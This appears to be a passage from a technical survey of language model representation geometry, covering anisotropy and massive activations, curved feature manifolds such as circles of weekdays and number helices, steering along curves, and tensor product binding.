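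Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the effect to individual coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖·‖v‖), so they averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. They also removed the coordinates with the largest terms, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained.

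| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Variance explained without it | Variance explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |
| word2vec | 0.13 | 3% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 99% | 95% |

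In BERT's layer 11, one of the 768 coordinates almost entirely determines which tokens look similar. Outlier coordinates like this one respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. Setting them to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions.

Larger models contain more extreme values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a "massive activation" as a single number in a token's vector that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size. In LLaMA-2 7B, the largest was 2,622, compared with a median of 0.2. The model had at most four massive activations among about 40,000 numbers, in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Outlier dimensions in the older sense are large at many tokens, and none of those in LLaMA-2 were coordinates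 where massive activations occurred.

Setting these four numbers to zero at layer 2 reduced LLaMA-2 7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead made no difference. The model depends on these numbers, but they act as constants and carry no information about the text. This is consistent with Timkey and van Schijndel's result, because they changed only the last four layers, and massive activations have most of their effect in earlier layers.

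### Current models and the likely causes

Recent models can be at least as anisotropic. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured 21 models at the layers where different languages seemed to share the most structure. The average cosine between random activations was 0.99 in Qwen3-8B, SmolLM3-3B and OPT-6.7B. Two principal components held 98% of the variance in the first two models, but it took 3,477 in OPT-6.7B, so the average cosine alone can't distinguish a shared offset from a few dominant directions.

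A single massive activation could produce the Qwen pattern. Suppose one token in 50 has the value 3,000 in some coordinate and all other tokens have 0 there. That coordinate's variance is 0.02 × 0.98 × 3,000², or 176,400. If the other 4,095 coordinates each have a variance of 1, that coordinate accounts for 98% of the total variance.

This led to a wrong conclusion from a method that first reduces activations to their main components. In Qwen3-8B, tokens from different languages overlapped in the two-dimensional plane that remained, which suggested that the languages shared a representation. But linear probes for the language were 96% to 99% accurate in the discarded dimensions, though they were at chance in the plane.

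The effect also occurs outside transformers. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 for the internal states of Mamba-130M, a model without attention. Input word vectors, however, are often close to isotropic. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) found average cosines of 0.01 to 0.13 in five of six open models and 0.45 in the smallest. The mean vector of GPT-OSS-120B had a length of 22, at least 60 times the length in four of the other models, but the average cosine was only 0.05. Its individual vectors must be much longer than their mean, so the length of the mean is weak evidence of anisotropy on its own.

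Researchers disagree about why activations share a direction. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews explanations based on word frequency, on using the same vectors for input and output, and on self-attention. It proposes instead that training amplifies the directions in which activations already vary. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) attributes anisotropic word vectors to Adam, the standard training algorithm, and improves the vectors by changing how Adam scales its updates.

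The mechanism behind massive activations is clearer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that one or two early blocks, usually MLPs, create them. For a few output coordinates, such a block computes roughly λ⟨s, h⟩² from its input h, where λ is very large and s is nearly the same direction for all of these coordinates. An input that points along s therefore makes the coordinates spike together, in fixed proportions. The first token's input reliably points along s because that token can attend only to itself. The large values persist in the residual stream until late blocks subtract them.

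*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrows the trigger to a single input coordinate of one such block. The purpose of these values is less certain. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) links the values' growth during training to resistance to small changes in the token embeddings.

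Models can work without outlier dimensions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in normalisation. The largest activation was 3,818 in the standard design and 520 when each block's output was also normalised, and the second design predicted text slightly better. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) puts a gate on the output of attention. This cut the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). Two models could therefore encode the same features and still give very different cosines.

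### Effects on each sense

In the subspace sense, a shared offset does no harm because it cancels in every difference. Massive activations also cancel if they have the same value in both inputs, but an outlier that varies between the inputs remains. Suppose one text in each pair ends in a full stop and the other doesn't, and this shifts an outlier coordinate by 40. Two pairs that otherwise have nothing in common could then have the differences (40, 1, 0) and (40, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.999 because they share a direction that encodes punctuation.

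Decodability is affected least, because a probe can adjust its weights to offset a rescaled coordinate and its constant to offset a shift. Yao and colleagues point out that a probe without a constant can't offset a shift this way.

A penalty on large weights also removes this protection. If a coordinate shrinks by a factor of ten, its weight must grow tenfold to compensate, and the penalty on the squared weight grows a hundredfold, so the probe may ignore a feature stored there. Even without a penalty, the scale of the coordinates influences which probe training finds when there are more dimensions than examples, because many probes then fit the data.

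The additive formula includes a constant a₀ that absorbs any offset, but the squared error used to train sparse autoencoders is still sensitive to outliers. A 1% error on a value of 2,557 adds as much squared error as reconstructing about 650 coordinates of size 1 as zero. In the example with one massive activation per 50 tokens, an autoencoder that reproduced only that coordinate would explain 98% of the variance.

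In the intervention sense, how strongly a steering vector acts depends on the length of the activation it is added to, because layer normalisation passes on little more than the activation's direction. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to an activation of length 60 turns it by about 9 degrees. At the first token of LLaMA-2 7B, where the activation has a length of about 3,000, the same addition turns it by only 0.2 degrees.

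Yao and colleagues note that conventions for steering differ too. One well-known method rescales its vectors to a common length across behaviours but not across layers, although activations grow longer with depth. Another doesn't rescale its vectors. The same steering coefficient, such as 5, can therefore produce different interventions in two papers.

### Corrections and what they cost

Timkey and van Schijndel tested several corrections by comparing cosines between words with human judgements of similarity. Centring helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier coordinates also varied widely. Standardising, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, worked best. It improved the match with human judgements in nearly every layer, and the late layers then did about as well as the middle ones. Earlier studies had concluded that late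 layers lose much of the information about similarity.

Removing the top principal components generally helped, but it failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. For RoBERTa, removing one component worked better than following a published rule of thumb and removing seven. Replacing values with their ranks improved every layer and needs no statistics from other texts, though it was often less effective than standardising.

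Each correction has a cost:

- Centring depends on which texts supply the mean. If (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) are the only two in the sample, their mean is (3, ½, ½) and their cosine after centring is −1, not 0.
- Standardising gives a coordinate that contains only noise the same weight as one that carries a feature. It also depends on the choice of axes, so rotating the activations first changes the result.
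- Removing components deletes any feature stored in them.
- Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so it magnifies the quietest directions most, and these are the hardest to estimate from limited data.

Whitening can also create right angles. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8. Their average square is 9 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, and the coordinates are uncorrelated, so whitening without centring divides the first coordinate by 3. This gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. Whitening any N linearly independent vectors this way makes them orthogonal, whatever they represent. With centring, the cosine between any two of them becomes −1/(N − 1), which is close to zero for large N.

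### Do random concepts look orthogonal too?

Park and colleagues' inner product is equivalent to whitening the word vectors and then taking ordinary inner products. In 2024, Golechha and co-authors argued that whitening, together with high dimension, explains the orthogonality that Park and colleagues reported.

Their argument starts with a model that has no more tokens than dimensions. Leaving centring aside, whitening makes the token vectors orthogonal, and we can give them length 1. Now invent a category containing tokens 1, 2 and 3, with the average p = (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)/3 as its vector, and a subcategory containing only token 1. Then

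⟨p, t₁ − p⟩ = ⟨p, t₁⟩ − ⟨p, p⟩ = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

Park and colleagues' theory predicts this right angle between a category's vector and the step from it to a subcategory's vector, but here the angle follows from counting tokens, and the categories are meaningless.

Real vocabularies have more tokens than the space has dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors orthogonal. Much of the near-orthogonality that remains is due to high dimension. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, which is 0.022 in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B.

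Golechha and co-authors then ran Park and colleagues' code on emotions and on five nonsense categories of around 100 unrelated items each. Both sets showed the same near-orthogonality as the animal hierarchy, and so did real categories when random numbers replaced the model's trained word vectors. The nonsense categories also formed polytopes. The researchers expected words for joy to have negative values along the sadness direction, because joy is the opposite of sadness, but the values were centred near zero.

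The objection about joy and sadness is weaker than the others. In Park and colleagues' framework for categories, the contrast between two values is the difference between their vectors, so the vectors don't need to point in opposite directions. If joy is (1, 0) and sadness is (0, 1), adding their difference, (1, −1), still favours joy over sadness.

The random categories are a serious problem for the orthogonality evidence. Park and colleagues meant the near-zero cosines to confirm their choice of inner product. If the same procedure makes nearly everything orthogonal, those cosines can't show that it identifies the concepts that vary freely. Lee and colleagues likewise say that the random-concept results weakened the original claim.

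Park and colleagues' test with held-out words is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on right angles. A nonsense category should fail the test, since its known members give no information about the held-out ones. The counting argument also doesn't explain the near-orthogonality that remained when parent and child words were sampled separately, because it requires every child word to be among the parent's. So the vectors do contain information about categories, but a right angle between two vectors is poor evidence that they do.

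### Controls for a geometric claim

A claim based on angles needs a baseline of random concepts that go through the same procedure, including any whitening. The random concepts should have the same number of words as the real ones and the same relations to each other, because the expected cosine isn't always zero. For example, if the vectors for English, French and German words are unrelated and equally long, the directions English⇒French and English⇒German still have a cosine of 0.5, since both subtract the English vector. Repeating the procedure with untrained word vectors tests whether training contributed anything to the result.

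Papers should show results before and after correction side by side, since whitening can turn a cosine of 0.8 into 0. Holmström and colleagues recommend also reporting the average cosine of random pairs and the number of components that account for most of the variance. With both figures, a reader can tell whether a high similarity score is unusual for that layer.

Researchers should also repeat the measurement without the outlier coordinates, and without the first token and punctuation, where massive activations occur. If a shared direction disappears, it probably encoded position or punctuation. Removing a coordinate from stored activations affects only the measurement. To test whether the model needs the information in a coordinate, researchers have to replace the coordinate with its average, rather than with zero, while the model runs. Zeroing a massive activation can break the model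 even though the activation is nearly constant and so carries little information.

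## Curved representations that are linear only locally

Centring and whitening change the lengths and angles in a representation, but no shift or invertible linear map can turn a closed loop into a straight line. In several language models, the activations for the days of the week form such a loop. The loop is an example of a feature manifold, the curve or surface that activations trace as one feature takes different values.

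### Seven days on a circle

Suppose the seven days of the week lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and each later day about 51 degrees further around. The inner product with Monday's vector is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the other four days, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. By symmetry, the same works for every day.

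Write v₀ to v₆ for the seven vectors, which all lie in a two-dimensional subspace. The steps from each day to the next sum to zero,

(v₁ − v₀) + (v₂ − v₁) + … + (v₀ − v₆) = 0,

because every vector appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If one direction u meant "later", every step would be a positive multiple of u, and positive multiples of one vector can't sum to zero.

This argument doesn't depend on the circle. It works just as well for seven orthogonal vectors, because any encoding must return to Monday after seven steps. The day's number in the week is a better test of the geometry, since a straight line could encode it easily. The best linear reading from the circle explains 66% of its variance and puts Monday after Wednesday:

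| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Linear reading | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

The four senses give different verdicts on the circle:

- Subspace sense: the step from Monday to Tuesday can have the same direction in every context, but "next day" has no direction of its own. Its steps fill a plane, so only the looser version with two dimensions holds.
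- Decodability sense: a line can separate any run of consecutive days, such as the weekend, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the others. By Cover's count, 44 of the 128 possible labellings are separable.
- Additive sense: this can hold, with the cosine and sine of the day's angle as two strengths.
- Intervention sense: the vector that turns Monday into Tuesday turns Friday into (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest in angle to Thursday.

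A network has to rotate the plane by 51 degrees to move every day of the week forward by one. A rotation is a linear map, but it is not the same as adding a fixed vector.

### How far a straight line works

A smooth curve is locally linear because its tangent approximates it over short distances. If p(t) is the point at distance t along the curve, then

p(t + δ) = p(t) + δ·p′(t) + e, with ‖e‖ ≤ ½κδ²,

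where κ is the largest curvature on that stretch. The error grows with the square of the step, so doubling the step roughly quadruples it. A circle of radius R has curvature 1/R. One day on the weekly circle is a step of 0.90 with an error of 0.39, almost half the step. On a circle for the whole year, one day is a step of 0.017, and the error is less than 1% of that.

Most of this error is at right angles to the tangent. At 30 degrees from the starting point on a unit circle, the tangent is off by 0.13 sideways and 0.02 along its direction. A linear probe along the tangent has only the smaller error, while a steering vector has both, so the probe can work over a range where steering already produces unnatural activations.

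Suppose the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle, and a linear probe learns to give −1 for February, 0 for March and 1 for April. Only one linear function on the circle's plane fits these values, and it gives 1.7 for May instead of 2, and 2 for June instead of 3. For August it gives 1, the same as for April, instead of 5. Testing the probe on new sentences about February, March and April would not reveal these errors.

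A probe or steering vector will therefore look globally valid if researchers test it only on inputs from the range used to fit it, or if the full range is short compared with the curve's radius. A steering vector will also look valid if they test only the two ends, because a straight line from one activation to another reaches the second however the curve bends between them.

### Circles of days and months

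*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) defines when a feature needs several dimensions. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together, and irreducible otherwise. For example, latitude and longitude are roughly independent, and breeds of dog, each with its own direction, don't occur together. The days of the week on a circle fit neither case, because knowing one coordinate of a day narrows down the other however one rotates the axes.

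To find examples, Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary vectors of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 Small, this produced circles of days, months and years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. In Mistral 7B, it produced circles of days and months. They found few other interpretable examples, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

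To test whether models use the circles, they gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

To intervene, they reduced the activation at the day's token to five principal components and trained a linear map from these to a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, and usually more than replacing all five components.

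The trained map alone is weak evidence that the days are in order. Seven averages span at most six dimensions after centring, so if the five components varied only with the day, a map trained on them would fit a circle with the days in random order with an average R² of 5/6. The circles in the top two principal components are stronger evidence, because those components were computed without using the order of the days. In Mistral's layer 30, "very early" and "very late" on a given day also fell towards the previous and next day, respectively.

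The circle could still consist of a separate feature for each value. Prieto and colleagues got a circle of months in autoencoders from words that occur together, but it disappeared as the compressed layer grew and the months' vectors became orthogonal. They suggest checking whether a pattern matches how often the values occur together. This check can't settle the question for months in a language model, because neighbouring months are close in time and also tend to appear in the same passages.

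### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have both a size and repeating digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activation for a whole number a from 0 to 99 as a linear function of a itself and of

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With a single period, this form would be a helix, a circle stretched along a line. They found evidence for it in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

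In the main test, the researchers gave GPT-J a problem with one wrong number and replaced the activation at that number with the helix's prediction for the right one. The table gives the resulting rise in the right answer's score at the best layer, along with the rises from using the real activation, its first nine principal components, and a polynomial fit with nine terms.

| Task | Real activation | Nine components | Helix | Polynomial |
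|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix captures most of what the model uses for addition and subtraction. For division, multiplication and the equation, the nine components did better, so the activations probably contain something that the helix leaves out. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the flexibility of the fit alone doesn't explain the result for numbers. It might still explain the result for weekdays.

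A number's size can be linearly decoded from a helix, even though the helix is curved, because one of its coordinates increases linearly with the number. In GPT-J, the first principal component is nearly linear in the number from 0 to 99. Over a wider range, it jumps at 100, so a probe for size could work on two-digit numbers but fail on three-digit ones.

Steering is harder, since a fixed vector can't produce the correct rotation on every circle from every starting point. Going from 23 to 24 changes the position on all four circles, and going from 24 to 25 reverses the change on the period-2 circle. Going from 23 to 33 leaves the positions on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 the same and changes only the straight part and the position on the period-100 circle. If the fit is right, a fixed vector should work better for adding 10 than for adding 1.

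*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) cites another case, the curves that Wes Gurnee and co-authors described in 2025 in a Claude model that counts characters.

### Why a curve would bend into extra dimensions

A circle needs only two dimensions, but the loops in language models' representations can use more. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots Mistral's representations of days and months in three dimensions and finds that the loops also curve through the third, which a flat plot hides.

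Their explanation is that bending makes more functions linearly readable. Suppose a value z between 0 and 1 has the activation (1, z). A linear probe can detect that z is above ½, but not that z is close to ½. If the activation is (1, z, z²), the linear reading

z − z² = ¼ − (z − ½)²

is highest at z = ½, so a threshold on it detects values near the middle. Each further power of z adds a dimension and more readable functions. Modell and colleagues offer this as a working hypothesis about what training favours, and they don't test it directly.

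They also proved a result about distance. Suppose that the cosine between the unit vectors for two nearby values depends only on the distance d between the values, as a smooth function g(d²) with g(0) = 1 and g′(0) < 0. The squared distance between the vectors is then

2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)·d²,

so every short step along the curve is √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the step between the values. Adding up short steps gives the same factor for any path. On the unit circle, g(d²) = cos d ≈ 1 − d²/2 and the factor is 1. The distance from Monday to Thursday is then 2.69 along the circle, which matches the angle between them, while the straight line is only 1.95 long.

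In GPT-2 Small, the years of the twentieth century follow the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but distances along it aren't proportional to the number of years. When Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation between distances on this scale and distances along the curve rose to 0.99. On the logarithmic scale, 1990 to 1999 is 4.7 times as long as 1900 to 1909. Since they adopted the logarithm only after the plain scale had failed, testing it on another model would be more informative. For dates of the year in an OpenAI embedding model, distances around an ordinary circle had a correlation of 0.97 with distances along the curve.

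### Steering along the curve

If natural activations follow a curve, steering could follow it too. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tried this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer, reduced them to 64 dimensions, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. To steer from one answer to another, they replaced the activation with successive points on this curve. For the baseline, they used points on a straight line between the same two averages.

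They fitted a second curve to the model's natural output probabilities and measured the total deviation of the steered outputs from it. A lower total means the outputs are more natural.

| Path | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |

The curved path did about 2.8 times better on average. Along it, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday, but on the straight path it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues call these jumps teleportation.

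A flat circle wouldn't necessarily produce such jumps. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the activation is 0.22 of the radius from the centre, in a direction between Tuesday and Wednesday. Its inner products with the day vectors would still be highest for those two days, though only slightly. If the seven days were orthogonal unit vectors, the midpoint would have an inner product of ½ with Monday and Thursday and 0 with the days between them. The jumps therefore suggest that the loop bends well out of a plane, or that later layers read it nonlinearly.

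Both paths end at the same average, so the improvement is only in the points along the way. The curve also passes through the averages for the intermediate days, which the straight line does not use. Comparing the curve with a path of straight segments through the same averages would show how much of the improvement comes from curvature and how much from passing through the intermediate averages.

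Wurgaft and colleagues found some independent support by searching in the opposite direction. They looked for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve, without requiring the activations themselves to follow a curve. The resulting paths matched the activation curve better than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

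Sarfati and colleagues studied a case where a straight path changes a second property. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and after about 100 numbers the model's predictions had roughly the right mean and standard deviation. As the mean went from 300 to 700, the activations traced a curve. Linear probes distinguished nine values of the mean with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer, but a probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 worked only on nearby means.

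When Sarfati and colleagues steered in a straight line from 300 towards 700, the predicted mean reached 500, but the predictions also became much more spread out. Steering along a smooth curve through the averages kept the standard deviation close to 100. In the intervention sense, the straight vector changed its target but wasn't selective. They show this in plots without a summary score, so the gain is hard to compare with other results.

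Most behaviours that people want to steer lack the known order that days and means have, so Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, learned the curvature from examples with and without a behaviour. Their method uses kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation among the coordinates and their products. They convert an activation to these new coordinates, where a straight line corresponds to a curve in the original ones, and add a fixed vector. They then convert the result back approximately and restore whatever the conversion left out.

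On artificial data, curved and straight steering did about equally well at low curvature, but straight steering broke down at high curvature. Results on language models were mixed. With Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, the curved method had a larger effect in seven of eight comparisons on multiple-choice behaviours. For power-seeking in Llama, it raised the probability of the matching answer by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for a straight vector. But in open-ended writing, it scored higher in only three of eight comparisons and tied in one. For rudeness in Llama, it scored 26 points, compared with 86 for the straight vector.

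Raval and colleagues attribute the gains to curved activation spaces, but their measure of curvature is doubtful. They trained networks to compress activations into a few numbers and expand them again, then divided distances along the learned surface by straight-line distances between the compressed codes. They treat ratios that differ from 1 as evidence against linearity, even though a flat surface would give a ratio of 3 if the expansion tripled every distance.

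### Curves as terms in a sum

If the day of the week is one feature, the circles refute the claim that every feature has one direction. They don't refute additivity. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and they propose a revised sum,

h(x) = V₁f₁(x) + V₂f₂(x) + …,

in which each fᵢ(x) is a short list of numbers instead of a single strength, and the matrix Vᵢ places that list in its own subspace.

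For this sum to hold, the curve must keep its shape when other features change, not just lie in a small subspace. One test is whether turning statements into questions shifts the whole loop of days without stretching or rotating it.

Sarfati and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the mean μ and standard deviation σ. They fitted one curve for changes in μ and another for changes in σ, then added the two to predict activations for new combinations. The predictions didn't match, which is evidence against additivity for these two features. Other features might still add up. The log-probability that a normal distribution gives to a number x is

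xμ/σ² − x²/(2σ²) + a constant,

so the output depends linearly on μ/σ² and 1/σ². An activation could be an exact sum of terms for those two quantities and still fail a test based on μ and σ.

Additivity alone also doesn't specify how intensity is represented. Under Olah's scaling condition from the Anthropic note, each day should lie on its own ray from a common zero point, as each hue does on the colour wheel. The representation of a faint mention of Tuesday should therefore point in the same direction as that of a strong one.

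The closest existing test is another experiment by Engels and colleagues. They placed Mistral's layer-5 activations at 100 angles and at distances from 0 to 2 from the circle's centre. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, as Olah's condition requires. But they recorded only the top answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether distance changed the model's confidence.

They also describe the loops from their sparse autoencoders as cones, with intensity as the radius. That fits the condition too, but a sparse autoencoder builds its reconstructions by scaling fixed vectors, so the rays may come from the autoencoder itself. Modell and colleagues rescaled every vector to length 1 before measuring the curves, which removes intensity.

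The number helix is a harder case because doubling the contribution of the number 5 would leave the circles at the angles for 5 but move the straight coordinate to the value for 10. The circles and the straight coordinate could both still represent 5 if another coordinate marked the presence of a number, because (1, 5) and (2, 10) have the same ratio. An experiment could scale the number's whole contribution from its zero point and check the model's sums. If the model still added 5, with only its confidence changing, the helix would behave linearly in Olah's sense. If the model began to add some other number, the contribution's length would affect what it represents, as in the onion representations of the recurrent networks.

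## Tensor products: binding by multiplication

A curve can encode which day a text mentions, but the meaning of most sentences also depends on how their parts fit together. Suppose an activation is the sum of one vector for each word. Then

h("cat chases dog") = cat + chases + dog = h("dog chases cat"),

because the order of addition makes no difference. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 would also get the same vector.

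A network has to record which word fills which position as well as which words are present. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. Paul Smolensky presented a solution in 1987 and published it in full in 1990. His method multiplies each word's vector by a vector for its position, then adds the products.

### Two animals in two roles

A tensor product representation assigns a vector f to each element of content, called a filler, and a vector r to each position, called a role. The tensor product f ⊗ r is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is fᵢrⱼ. The sum of the matrices for all the filler-role pairs in a sentence represents the whole sentence.

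Let "cat" be (1, 0) and "dog" (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (1, 1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so we leave it out. The table gives the two rows of each matrix.

| | "cat chases dog" | "dog chases cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's matrix | (1, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (1, 0) |
| Object's matrix | (0, 0), (1, 1) | (1, 1), (0, 0) |
| Sum | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (1, 1), (1, 0) |

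The sums now differ. To find out who did what, we multiply the sum by an unbinding vector u, which has an inner product of 1 with one role vector and 0 with the others. Here the unbinding vectors are (1, −1) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. They match the probe vectors for "cat" and "happy" in the earlier example because the role vectors match those features' representation vectors.

For "cat chases dog", the subject's unbinding vector gives

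(1·1 + 0·(−1), 1·1 + 1·(−1)) = (1, 0),

which is "cat", and the object's gives (0, 1), which is "dog". For the other sentence, the same two vectors give "dog" and "cat". In general,

(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …)uⱼ = f₁⟨r₁, uⱼ⟩ + f₂⟨r₂, uⱼ⟩ + … = fⱼ.

Exact unbinding requires linearly independent role vectors. If r₃ = αr₁ + βr₂, then any unbinding vector u₃ whose dot product with r₁ and r₂ is 0 also has a dot product of 0 with r₃, not the required 1. So n-dimensional role vectors allow exact unbinding for at most n roles, though approximate unbinding can handle more.

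If both roles had the same vector r, the sum would be (cat + dog) ⊗ r, and the order would be lost again. If the role vectors are parallel but differ in length, the order can survive, but linear unbinding fails. In the toy onion representation, for example, the roles are the single numbers 1 and 0.4, so BA becomes 1·B + 0.4·A.

A network's activation is a vector rather than a matrix, so researchers usually list the matrix's entries in a row, written vec, and allow a linear map W and a constant b that are the same for every input:

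h = W vec(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b.

### How binding changes the four senses

The tensor product is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the filler for a fixed role and in the role for a fixed filler. Doubling either vector doubles the product, but doubling both quadruples it.

The additive sense holds if the features are filler-role pairs, such as "the cat is the subject", because each pair contributes a fixed vector, W vec(f ⊗ r). The additive sense fails if the features are "a cat is mentioned" and "a dog is mentioned", because the vector "cat" contributes depends on its role.

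Each pair is also linearly decodable if the filler vectors are linearly independent too and W preserves the linear independence of the pairs. In the example, the top-left entry minus the top-right entry is 1 when the cat is the subject and 0 when the dog is.

A single linear probe that detects whether any given word is the subject is harder to find. If two words had opposite vectors, f and −f, any linear probe whose output rose when one word moved from object to subject would have an output that fell when the other did. A quadratic probe, which can multiply entries of the activation together, doesn't have this limitation.

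*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) included a quadratic probe for this reason, but linear probes already did well. In Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma-3 models, linear probes on the full activation recovered whether a word was the agent or the patient almost perfectly, even for word pairs left out of training. When limited to the part of the activation built from a few directions tied to individual vocabulary words, they did worse than on a random subspace of equal size. That part resembles the plain sum, although the full activation distinguishes the roles.

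In the subspace sense, "cat to dog" has one offset for each role:

- as subject, (dog − cat) ⊗ (1, 0), with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0);
- as object, (dog − cat) ⊗ (1, 1), with rows (−1, −1) and (1, 1).

These are 45 degrees apart, as are the two role vectors, though W can change the angle. Within a role, the offset is the same in every sentence, so "cat to dog as subject" has a single direction.

Interventions also have to specify the role, because no fixed vector turns "cat" into "dog" wherever it occurs. Adding dog − cat in the subject role changes "cat chases dog" to "dog chases dog". Adding the same vector to "dog chases cat" leaves "cat" as the object and turns the subject into 2·dog − cat, which isn't the vector of either animal.

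Tensor products are large. A filler and a role of 64 numbers each give 4,096 products. Circular convolution, the operation in Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, adds these products in groups. For vectors of two numbers, it gives (f₁r₁ + f₂r₂, f₁r₂ + f₂r₁), which is the same length as the filler, but unbinding is then generally approximate. Elementwise multiplication keeps only f₁r₁ and f₂r₂. The onion edits that worked in trained recurrent networks have this form, because they scale each coordinate of a token's vector by a factor that depends on position. All these schemes are linear functions of the full tensor product, so for each one there is a W that reproduces it, and we can't tell from a good fit which one a network uses.

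### Fitting tensor products to networks

The early evidence came from small recurrent networks. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues trained networks to encode up to six digits in one activation vector and then reproduce them (*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, 2018). They chose a set of roles, then learned the filler vectors, role vectors and linear map that best approximated the activations. They gave these approximations to the network's decoder, the part that writes the output, without retraining it.

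For networks that read from left to right, the decoder still got more than 99% of the sequences right when each role combined a digit's position from the start with its position from the end. It got 87% right using only positions from the start, and 11% using only positions from the end.

The method failed for bidirectional networks, which had also learned the task less well. For four sentence encoders of the time, structured roles were hardly better on most tests than giving every word the same role, which amounts to summing the word vectors.

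Zhang and McCoy (2026) applied the same approach to current models in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They first trained three types of recurrent network to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. The fitted tensor products explained an average of 94% of the variance in the activations, and the decoders produced the correct output from these products 99.97% of the time.

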